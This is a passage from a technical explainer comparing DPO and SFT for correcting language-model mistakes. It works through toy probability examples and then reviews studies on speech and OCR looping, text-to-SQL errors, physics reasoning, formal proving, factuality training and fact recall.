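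However, an answer whose score stays the same can still gain probability when another answer loses it. Suppose the reference answer has probability 0.10, the model's usual mistake 0.60, and another wrong answer 0.30. The developer trains on one pair, the reference answer against the usual mistake. In the first small SFT step, seven-eighths of the probability that the usual mistake loses goes to the reference answer, and the rest goes to the other wrong answer. In the first small DPO step, each of those two answers gets half.

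As DPO continues, it raises the reference answer's score and lowers the usual mistake's score by the same amount. A margin of $\Delta$ therefore multiplies the reference answer's weight in the softmax by $e^{\Delta/2}$ and the mistake's by $e^{-\Delta/2}$. The softmax then rescales the weights so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Margin | Reference answer | Usual mistake | Other wrong answer | Loss at β = 0.1 |
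|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.644 |
| 1.79 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.608 |
| 2.20 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.589 |
| 4.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.513 |

The reference answer becomes as probable as the usual mistake at a margin of $\ln 6$, or 1.79, but by then the other wrong answer leads with a probability of 0.38. A model that always gives its most probable answer would switch from the usual mistake to the other wrong answer at a margin of 1.39, and to the reference answer only beyond $2\ln 3$, or 2.20. If training stopped between those two margins, the model would no longer give the mistake in the dataset, but its answer would still be wrong.

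SFT does better in this example. With small steps in the same table, the reference answer and the usual mistake become equally likely at about 0.37 each, and by then the other wrong answer has dropped to 0.25. Adding a second pair that prefers the reference answer to the other wrong answer fixes this problem for DPO. Equal training on both pairs makes the reference answer and the usual mistake equally likely at 0.40 and leaves the other wrong answer at 0.20. So rejecting only a model's most frequent mistake works less well when the model has a second common one. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO in a table converges quickly to its theoretical optimum when the comparisons cover all pairs of answers evenly, but a correction dataset has only a few pairs per prompt.

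### How often DPO reverses a wrong order

In the example, the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.589 by the time the reference answer takes the lead. On a training chart that looks like a run that has barely started. A low loss can mislead in the other direction, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, showed with a short theorem. Let $c$ be the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the chosen answer under the reference model, so that $c$ is positive when the model starts with the two in the wrong order. After training, the chosen answer is at least as probable as the rejected one if and only if

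$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This follows because the order reverses exactly when the margin reaches $c$, and the loss always falls as the margin grows. In the example, $c$ is $\ln 6$, which gives the 0.608 in the table. Long answers can have a much larger gap $c$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.127 before the order reverses for a gap of 20, and to 0.007 for a gap of 50. The weight in the gradient also shrinks as the margin grows. For a gap of 50, it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the order reverses, so most of the weight is gone before the model prefers the right answer.

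Chen and colleagues then measured how often reversals happen. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked 1,000 sampled training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order had switched to the right one. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. Most of the public preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, put fewer than 60% of pairs in the right order.

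These results date from 2024 and come from small models, and correction pairs may be easier or harder to learn than the pairs used there. A single rater labelled each HH-RLHF pair, so many labels are debatable, and Chen and colleagues found that the easily learned pairs were shorter and had clearer labels. Correction pairs for short factual or numerical answers should also be shorter and more clearly labelled. But when someone else wrote the reference answer and the model wrote the mistake, the model probably starts out assigning a much higher probability to its own text. Whether the model ranks one particular text above another is also an imperfect measure of success, because it may have many other ways to word the right answer. Chen and colleagues do not recommend this ranking as a measure of quality.

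Later work disagrees about the remedy. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the early fading of the weight "premature satisfaction". In their example, with $\beta = 1$, the weight has already fallen to 0.119 when training has cut the wrong answer's lead in log-probability from 3 to 1. A better reference model helps only partly. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4, about 45% of pairs started in the wrong order even with a reference model that had already had preference training.

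Their fix is to treat the reference model as rating the two answers equally whenever it rates the rejected one higher. The weight then stays above one-half until the model being trained ranks the two correctly. In one controlled comparison, this modestly raised the share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly, from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fix can amplify label errors when the label is wrong and the reference model's ranking is right. This is a particular risk for correction, because a wrong reference answer produces a wrong label.

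*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite, reducing the weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, FocalPO won 49.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a GPT-4 model, against 47.5% for DPO. A version that gave those pairs more weight did worse than DPO.

The two papers define the wrong order differently, so they conflict less than they appear to. Yuan and colleagues compare the model's own probabilities for the two answers. Liu and colleagues use the sign of the margin, which starts at zero for every pair, so a negative margin means that training has made the pair worse. One likely cause is a bad label, and giving such a pair less weight makes sense. A pair that has improved but is still in the wrong order by the model's own probabilities has a positive margin, and *FocalPO* treats it as correct. Its results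 therefore provide little evidence about whether giving such pairs more weight would help. Neither paper's main tests measure whether a model corrects its factual or mathematical errors.

### What changes in a real network

In a language model, how targeted DPO is depends on where the two answers diverge. In the ticket example, they are identical up to the price of a child's ticket. This shared opening contributes the same term to both log-probabilities, so its gradient cancels. At the first token that differs, both answers have the same context, so the table applies exactly. DPO raises the score of one token, lowers the score of the other and leaves all other tokens' scores unchanged.

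After that point the contexts differ, so the updates from the two answers no longer cancel directly. The remaining tokens of the chosen answer get a weighted SFT update, and those of the rejected answer get the reverse. Reversed SFT lowers the rejected token and raises every other token in proportion to its probability, so tokens that were already likely gain the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces several side effects of DPO to this reversed update, including a fall in the probability of the chosen answer. If two answers differ from the first word, almost none of the update cancels directly. DPO is therefore much less targeted on pairs with unrelated wording than on pairs that differ by one mistake.

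SFT has the opposite problem with similar answers. Raising the probability of the whole reference answer also raises the probability of its opening, and so of any wrong answer that starts the same way. Lin and Han measured this "pull-up" effect on about 4,000 maths problems that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct each answer with as few changes as possible. SFT on the corrections alone also made the original wrong answers more probable. SFT can therefore raise the probability of a mistake that closely resembles the correction, when one would expect it to fall.

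Lin and Han also ran a control to separate the effect of the weight from that of the rejected answers. They trained on the corrected answers alone, with a DPO-style weight that shrinks as the corrected answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. The table gives the average score on six maths benchmarks, the IFEval score for following instructions, and the score on a Connect 4 reasoning test, which was not part of the training data.

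| Training | Maths | IFEval | Connect 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 | 10.9 |
| SFT on corrections | 50.5 | 80.0 | 14.1 |
| Weighted SFT on corrections | 45.3 | 83.7 | 35.2 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 | 31.8 |

The weighted version preserved instruction-following without any rejected answers, so the weight seems to account for much of DPO's advantage over SFT there. The weighted methods may also have changed the model less, since neither improved the maths score meaningfully, but their large gains on Connect 4 suggest that this is not the full explanation. For fixing the maths errors in the dataset, however, SFT on the corrections worked better than DPO. Lin and Han argue that DPO can reduce its loss by lowering the probability of the rejected answer without raising that of the chosen one. They got the best maths score, 52.1, with a loss that rewards the two changes separately.

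All of a network's answers also depend on the same parameters, so an update for one pair affects answers that appear nowhere in the dataset. Correction depends on this, because a model that stored each prompt separately in a table could only memorise its corrections. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses a simplified model between these two cases, in which each answer has a set of features. A DPO update changes the parameters in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' features, which also affects other answers that have some of those features. If the two answers differ in whether they apply the child discount, the update should help with other ticket problems.

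Shared parameters can also do harm, even when the labels are perfectly reliable. The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, as a lookup table can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when it cannot. Answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start, $\theta=0$ and all three answers are equally likely.

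Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins most of them, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes A more likely but also makes B, the best answer, less likely. With $\beta$ at 2, and ignoring the few other comparisons, $\theta$ settles at 0.5. The probability of A is then 0.51 and that of B only 0.19, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.88. A network with billions of parameters will rarely link the probabilities of two answers so rigidly. But it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the exact theoretical optimum to be out of reach in general. When DPO is used for correction, this example is a reason to test prompts the model used to answer correctly as well as those it got wrong.

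### Where each kind of training would end

Perfectly minimising the SFT loss and the DPO loss can also produce different models, according to *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025). With one reference answer per prompt, the SFT loss reaches zero only when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. The DPO loss approaches zero whenever the rejected answer becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to the chosen one, so the chosen answer can end up with almost any probability.

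In their example, the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the dataset prefers the first to the second. A model with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, although the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model. That model is a valid optimum, but small DPO steps would never lead there if each answer had its own independent score. They would leave the third score fixed and keep raising the first, so the first answer's probability would climb from 0.3 towards 1. When the answers share parameters, an update can also raise the third answer's score, and the loss does not penalize this.

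Yin and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough when a task has a checkable best answer, because the model should then give that answer every time. DPO should help more when the reference answer may not be the best one available, because it lets the model move to a better one. They tested this on six code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured correctness as the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five generated programs passed all the tests. Adding DPO after SFT left this share unchanged for one model and lowered it by 0.2 to 2.4 points for the other five.

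For efficiency, where a program faster than the reference may exist, the measure was the share of problems with at least one program that was both correct and more efficient than a baseline solution. DPO after SFT raised this share for four of the six models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500. Among the programs that passed the tests, the proportion that beat the baseline rose for five models. The evidence that DPO adds little for correctness is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it helps with efficiency. The programs in the training pairs came from the benchmark's human-written solutions and from larger models, so the experiment did not test DPO on a model's own mistakes.

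## Does DPO fix the errors it is aimed at?

A direct test would train a model with DPO on its own failures, then compare it on new prompts with the same model given more SFT. Few published studies do this. The closest found a very large improvement, but the error it targeted, a speech model getting stuck in a loop, is unusually easy to recognise. Improvements are much smaller, and sometimes absent, for reasoning errors such as joining the wrong database tables or applying the wrong law of physics.

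### Loops in speech transcripts

Li and colleagues used SFT to train the speech recognition model Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe doctors and patients. When the SFT model got stuck in a loop, the software cut it off, and speech could go missing from the transcript. They ran DPO on these loops for one epoch with $\beta$ at 0.1, separately for English and Chinese. They used three random seeds for each language and new failures for each seed.

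Their main measure, role accuracy, is the share of speaker turns that the transcript contains and assigns to the right speaker, so a missing turn counts as an error. The averages on held-out interviews were:

| Training after SFT | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.570 |
| More SFT | 0.684 | 0.568 |
| DPO with artificial failures | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| DPO with the model's own failures | 0.973 | 0.757 |

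More SFT raised accuracy slightly in English and not at all in Chinese, so seeing more correct transcripts can't account for the gains from DPO. Li and colleagues don't report the learning rate or length of this SFT control. A better-tuned control might have scored higher, but only a much higher score would change the conclusion. The artificial failures, which included swapped speakers, truncated transcripts and invented loops, produced about four-fifths of the English gain and three-fifths of the Chinese one, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on the model's own failures.

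DPO also made scores vary less between seeds. The English SFT model scored from 0.41 to 0.79 depending on the seed. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.205 to 0.002 after DPO on real failures, and to 0.037 after DPO on artificial ones.

Roughly nine-tenths of the English gain came from recovering missing turns, an estimate based on the role accuracies and the following figures. Loops left 33.6% of the speech untranscribed before DPO and 3.2% after it. Among transcribed turns, the share with the right speaker rose only from 95.4% to 98.3%.

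In Chinese, the SFT model dropped far fewer turns, and most of the gain from DPO came from better speaker labelling. The share of transcribed turns with the right speaker rose from 62.3% to 75.9%, even though the researchers had selected the failures only for looping. They don't explain this. The correct transcripts in the pairs may have taught the model something about speakers, but more SFT on correct transcripts should then have helped too, and it didn't. After DPO, the Chinese model hardly ever dropped a turn, but it still assigned about a quarter of the transcribed turns to the wrong speaker.

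The English model also started from an unusually high error rate. After SFT, its word error rate was 45.5%, compared with about 10% for conventional pipelines that Li and colleagues tested, which transcribe with Whisper and identify the speakers in a separate step. The best of these pipelines had a role accuracy of 0.758. SFT had therefore probably caused much of the looping that DPO then removed, bringing the word error rate down to 4.8%. The English audio was also synthetic, because the dataset includes only the patient's side of each interview and the researchers re-created both voices with a speech synthesiser. The weaker Chinese results come from real conversations with disguised voices and are probably a better guide to what a developer can expect.

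### Loops in scanned pages

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (*DharmaOCR*, 2026) found a similar effect in models that read scanned documents. They ran SFT and then DPO on five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. A page counted as a loop if the model reached its output limit and its output contained repeated passages. The paper gives loop rates as percentages, but counts are more informative with so few pages. The score averages two measures of similarity to the correct transcription, where 1 is a perfect match.

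| Model | Loops after SFT | Loops after DPO | Score after SFT | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.01% (5 pages) | 0.40% (2) | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 1.61% (8) | 0.20% (1) | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.61% (8) | 1.01% (5) | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.23% (16) | 1.41% (7) | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.13% (80) | 4.03% (20) | 0.640 | 0.654 |

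The paper's largest relative reduction, 87.6%, is a fall from eight pages to one. A difference of three pages, as with olmOCR and the larger Qwen model, could easily be chance. Gemma's result is much less likely to be chance, and the drop in loops across all five models is also some evidence of a real effect.

In the smaller Qwen model, DPO only partly undid a side effect of SFT. The model looped on 3 pages before any fine-tuning, 16 after SFT, and 7 after DPO. Meanwhile, its transcription score fell from 0.819 to 0.793. Fewer loops should have raised the score a little, so its transcriptions of other pages probably got worse.

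This study tests correction less directly than the speech study. Four of the fine-tuned models transcribed each of 23,726 training pages, and a judge model scored the four candidates and the reference transcription. Cardoso and colleagues kept 49,170 pairs after filtering, with looping text as the rejected answer wherever possible. Because the candidates came from four models, the rejected answers were often errors by a model other than the one being trained. They also had no control with more SFT, so the results can't separate the effect of the rejected answers from that of further training.

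There is good reason to expect DPO to reduce loops. Cardoso and colleagues explain that each repetition of a phrase tends to make the next one more probable, so a loop sustains itself once it has begun. SFT gives the model no practice recovering from its own repetition because it trains only on correct text. DPO can directly lower the probability of repetition when the rejected answer contains the loop. A few hundred examples may be enough to represent the problem, since loops look much the same in any recording or document.

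### Errors in database queries

Mistakes in code vary much more from prompt to prompt. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They ran SFT on ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, sampled several queries per question from each, and ran the queries on the database. They then paired a query that returned the right records with one that didn't, both from the same model.

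Liu and colleagues first applied DPO after SFT to ten models and tested them on the 1,534 test questions of Bird, a text-to-SQL benchmark. DPO changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.8 percentage points and made six of the models worse. They then had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step explanation leading to each reference query, and repeated SFT and DPO with this reasoning in the answers. This time DPO improved all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. DPO still helped when a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations, so the benefit seems to come from including the reasoning rather than from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

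The table shows how many of the SFT model's errors DPO fixed for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It lists some of the 17 error types and the total for all 17.

| Error after SFT | Fixed without written reasoning | Fixed with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or duplicate values overlooked | 3 of 31 (10%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Tables joined wrongly | 12 of 77 (16%) | 18 of 56 (32%) |
| Dates handled wrongly | 6 of 26 (23%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
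| Hallucinated database details | 14 of 59 (24%) | 28 of 102 (27%) |
| Wrong aggregation, such as a sum or average | 5 of 75 (7%) | 12 of 66 (18%) |
| Wrong table | 12 of 92 (13%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| Query doesn't run | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| All types | 86 of 643 (13%) | 145 of 634 (23%) |

Even with written reasoning, DPO did not fix more than three-quarters of the errors. It did best on overlooked details, which a model can plausibly get right once training draws attention to them. Written reasoning also helped with wrong joins. Two tables often connect only through a third, and writing out the steps gives the model a chance to work that out before it starts the query. Finding the right table in a large database remained difficult with or without reasoning. Many of the counts are small, so the ranking of error types is only approximate.

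DPO also broke queries that had been right. Without written reasoning, it fixed 86 errors, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or about three questions, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed. With reasoning, it fixed 145 errors and accuracy rose by 4.5 points, or about 69 questions, which implies roughly 80 new errors. Liu and colleagues likewise report that new errors were about as common in both cases, and that DPO with reasoning fixed more hallucinations but also introduced more.

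A developer who retested only the failed prompts would have seen 13% of the errors disappear and might have called the run a success. Some of these fixes were probably not specific to DPO, since almost any further training changes some of a model's borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The study had no control run with more SFT, so we can't tell how many.

As DPO continued, the accuracy of the version without reasoning peaked and then declined, although the reward implied by the DPO formula kept rising for the answers it generated. The share of its queries that wouldn't run rose from 2.0% after SFT to 19.6% after DPO. For the version with reasoning, this share fell from 7.6% to 5.1%.

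### Errors in physics problems

Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, studied how preference training changes the kinds of error that small models make in physics. They ran SFT on four models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, using 2,494 worked problems, and then trained them on pairs of correct and faulty solutions. They used IPO instead of the standard DPO loss. IPO is a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, so it doesn't keep increasing the margin. They planted the faults themselves, in the steps that carry out a solution rather than those that interpret the problem. The experiment therefore shows whether a model stops making the kind of error it was trained against, but provides little evidence about training on a model's own failures.

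Overall accuracy barely changed after DPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, it changed by −0.3, 0.0, +0.1 and +1.1 points for the four models. On PhysicsQA, one of the benchmarks, human graders sorted the errors in the wrong solutions by type. A solution could contain more than one type, so a model's percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Model | Calculation error, SFT → DPO | Wrong concept, SFT → DPO | Misread problem, SFT → DPO |
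|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.0% → 38.9% | 49.5% → 83.9% | 4.6% → 16.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 30.0% | 93.0% → 97.3% | 38.7% → 25.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.4% → 38.7% | 55.8% → 80.7% | 6.4% → 9.1% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 62.5% → 27.8% | 44.6% → 55.6% | 6.7% → 8.3% |

Calculation errors, the type closest to the planted faults, became much less common in two models and slightly less common in a third. But in all four models a larger share of the wrong solutions now applied the wrong law or principle.

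These percentages are shares of the wrong solutions only, so fixing many solutions whose only fault was arithmetic would raise the share of conceptual errors even if they became no more frequent. Such fixes can't explain Qwen's jump from 49.5% to 83.9%, because its accuracy on PhysicsQA rose by less than one point. The graders assessed only solutions that followed a required format, so a change in which solutions qualified may explain part of the shift. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, the study gives no sign that training against faulty working helps a model choose the right physics, and some sign that it can do harm.

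### New solutions or steadier ones?

DPO seems to help more on problems where only some of a model's sampled attempts fail than on problems where all of them do. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to translate a problem into formal logic and send it to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The model can revise its translation after seeing the result. SFT used successful transcripts from a larger teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. DPO paired these with transcripts in which the same teacher failed or reached the right answer with weak support from Z3.

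Each model attempted 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks four times. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, DPO raised the share of problems solved on all four attempts from 89.2% to 91.7%, a gain of about 180 problems. The share solved at least once rose only from 99.5% to 99.8%. After DPO, the model solved 25 problems that the SFT model had missed on every attempt, but failed to solve eight that the SFT model had solved, a net gain of 17. The models with 9 and 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with net gains of five and seven.

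Since 99.5% of problems were already solved at least once in four attempts, that share could hardly rise. Many of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so one of the four attempts can be correct by luck. But the pattern was similar on five harder benchmarks, where the 4-billion-parameter SFT model solved only 71.5% of problems at least once. DPO raised that share to 71.8%, and it raised the share solved on all four attempts from 40.9% to 43.9%. This fits the derivation of DPO, in which the best model reweights answers that the reference model already gives some probability.

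Steadier answers help someone who asks a question only once. For the smallest model, the average accuracy of a single attempt on the full test set rose from 96.0% to 97.0%. But DPO is unlikely to solve many of the problems that the SFT model never solves.

### Would more SFT have done as well?

On the five harder benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues also continued SFT on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the same amount of training computation as DPO. It did about as well:

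| Training | Average accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in four | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

The test covered 1,000 problems, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. The model given more SFT was slightly more consistent than the DPO model. Of the problems it solved at least once, it solved 62.9% on every attempt, compared with 61.1% for the DPO model.

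This is very different from the speech study, where more SFT achieved almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that the rejected answers in *Sequent-Prover* came from the teacher, and the smaller model may never have been likely to make the same mistakes. The type of error probably matters too, because SFT on the corrections also beat DPO in Lin and Han's maths experiment, which used the trained model's own wrong answers.

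DPO had a clearer advantage in models that read images. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 pairs from a public preference dataset to train one copy of a model with SFT on the chosen answers and another with DPO on the full pairs. (They count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning.) In one configuration, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than SFT on reading text and charts, and 2.4 points higher on other tasks that depend closely on the image. On questions that rely more on scientific or mathematical knowledge, its advantage was only about 0.3 points.

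In a separate comparison, DPO on 3,000 pairs scored 60.4 on average and SFT on 40,000 examples scored 59.5. Song and colleagues matched the number of examples in their main comparison but not the computation, and each DPO example contains two answers. The pairs were general preference data rather than the models' own errors. Even so, SFT scored lower with more than ten times as many examples, so a modest amount of extra SFT is unlikely to have closed the gap.

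DPO barely improved accuracy in Feng and Yang (2026), *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. The best SFT model was right on 89.87% of 40,430 development examples, and DPO raised this to 90.05%, or about 73 more correct answers. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and picked the best checkpoint on the same examples, so they don't treat the difference as statistically significant.

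DPO can add little to SFT when a task has only two possible answers. Raising the probability of the right label lowers that of the wrong one by the same amount, so SFT already trains the model away from the wrong label. DPO without SFT reached 89.46%, close to the SFT result, which is consistent with the two methods learning from nearly the same signal.

Feng and Yang also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the original, DPO gained 0.19 points with 97 pairs from the sonnets used in SFT and 0.28 with 65 pairs from new ones. Scores from repeated sampling of the same SFT model had a standard deviation of 0.28, so neither gain is convincing. Adding more rejected attempts for each of the same 65 prompts, for a total of 325 pairs, removed the gain.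 The loss formula in the paper omits the reference model, so the training may not have been standard DPO. A sonnet also has no single correct continuation, so this tests imitation more than correction.

### Compared with online reinforcement learning

When software can check the answers, a developer can use online reinforcement learning instead. The model generates new answers throughout training, so each update responds to the mistakes it is making at that point, including new ones. Ordinary DPO uses failures collected beforehand, so if the model replaces one mistake with another that isn't in the dataset, DPO has no examples of the new mistake to train on.

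Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared the two on false claims in long answers. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an automatic fact-checker that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one on the web. For DPO, they sampled ten answers per question and built about 3,700 pairs in which the chosen answer had a higher share of supported claims. The online method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more probable. A GPT-4o judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The averages over six benchmarks were:

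| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO did nearly as well as GRPO on the targeted error, but it made the model's answers less helpful, and the judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

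But Chen and colleagues trained only GRPO for helpfulness. They gave it a bonus when a judge model preferred the new answer to the original one, and they selected the DPO pairs for factual precision and similar length. When they removed the bonus, the judge preferred GRPO's answers only 43.5% of the time, so the bonus accounts for about 11 of the 16.6 points that separate GRPO from DPO in the table. Applying the same test of helpfulness when choosing DPO pairs would probably narrow the gap, though the study didn't try this.

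The physics study found a much larger advantage for online training. Jaiswal and colleagues had GPT-4o find the first wrong step in a model's solution, explain the error and give feedback, which could include the relevant formulas or a corrected calculation. The model then revised its solution and received a higher reward the further it got without a mistake. Average accuracy was 9 to 20 points higher than with DPO, depending on the model.

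This comparison heavily favours the online method, which had detailed help from a much stronger model during training and ran for 60 epochs, while DPO ran for one. Online training, the stronger model's help and the extra epochs together worked far better than one pass over planted errors, but the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from training online. Conceptual errors were still the most common kind for all four models, appearing in 43% to 69% of the wrong solutions.

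Other comparisons also disagree. Reinforcement learning worked better than DPO for Do and colleagues' simulated students but slightly worse for Olmo 3, where using both worked best. A developer with a reliable checker can therefore use both, and DPO may be useful preparation for online training.

Checking can also be too slow or take too much computing power to do throughout training. The original fact-checker took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues had to rebuild it to get this below five seconds. Even then, it used 32 graphics processors during GRPO, on top of the 40 that trained the model and generated its answers, whereas their DPO run used 16. Liu and colleagues considered online training infeasible for SQL because running the queries takes so much memory and processor time. With DPO, they had to run each sampled query only once, before training began.

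## Can DPO teach a model facts it does not know?

DPO is a poor way to teach a model a fact that its earlier training didn't include. Researchers have inserted single facts with a DPO-like loss, but only by training heavily on each one. In studies that add many facts at once, most of the new knowledge comes from further pretraining, and DPO mainly helps the model use it.

### When the right answer starts near zero

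Suppose someone asks a model who won a local election held after its training data ended, and the winner was Osei. The model gives "Osei" a probability of one in a million, "Smith" 0.6, "Jones" 0.3, and all other names 0.1 combined. One in a million is not extreme for an unfamiliar answer, since a three-token name has that probability if each token has a probability of 1%.

A developer collects this mistake and trains on one pair, with Osei as the chosen answer and Smith as the rejected one. In the table model used earlier, DPO raises Osei's score, lowers Smith's and does not change the others.

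| Margin | Osei | Smith | Jones | All other names | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1% | 74% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| 13.3 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 75% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.01% | 71% | 24% | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 25.2 | 43% | 0.0003% | 43% | 14% | 0.07 | 0.000003 |

At a margin of 10, Smith has almost no probability left, but the answers outside the pair now hold 99%. Osei becomes more likely than Smith past a margin of 13.3, where each has a probability of only 0.19%. Osei becomes as likely as Jones at a margin of about 25.2.

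By then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.07 with β at 0.1, and to almost nothing with β at 0.5. If the step size stays small and constant, reaching this margin at β = 0.1 takes about 30 times as many steps as the earlier example took, where the right answer started at 0.10. At β = 0.5 it takes nearly 100,000 times as many. Real optimisers rescale their steps, so these ratios only indicate the scale of the problem.

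Rejecting Smith also doesn't make Osei more likely relative to Jones. Only the chosen half of the pair does that. SFT on "Osei", by contrast, would lower the probability of both Jones and Smith, and its training signal would stay strong as long as Osei remained improbable.

The ideal DPO solution doesn't rule out learning the name. It has to multiply Osei's probability by around a million, which a low beta allows. Chen and colleagues, whose theorem about reversing a wrong order gives the 13.3 above, also derive the ideal ratio between two answers when a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the chosen one:

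$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi^*(y_r)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is $4^{10}$, about a million, but with $\beta=0.5$ it is only 16. If Osei beat every other name in 80% of comparisons, the ideal model at $\beta=0.1$ would give Osei about half the probability. But a correction dataset has only one or two of those comparisons, and a normal training run ends well before the model reaches that ideal. This fits the result for Sequent-Prover, where DPO barely changed the set of problems that the models could solve at least once.

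### Is the fact missing, or hard to retrieve?

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the relevant fact. For example, it may complete a Wikipedia passage about Oasis by naming the Boardwalk club as the site of their first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

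A fact counted as stored if the model usually supplied it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly without that text. Two of the questions followed the order of the source and two reversed it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, against 84.6% from the most-visited. In models built to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

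Smaller models store fewer facts. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, and most of the DPO experiments described so far used models in this size range. Testing on Wikipedia also favours the models because developers rely on it heavily for pretraining, whereas even the largest model would not have stored a company's internal price list.

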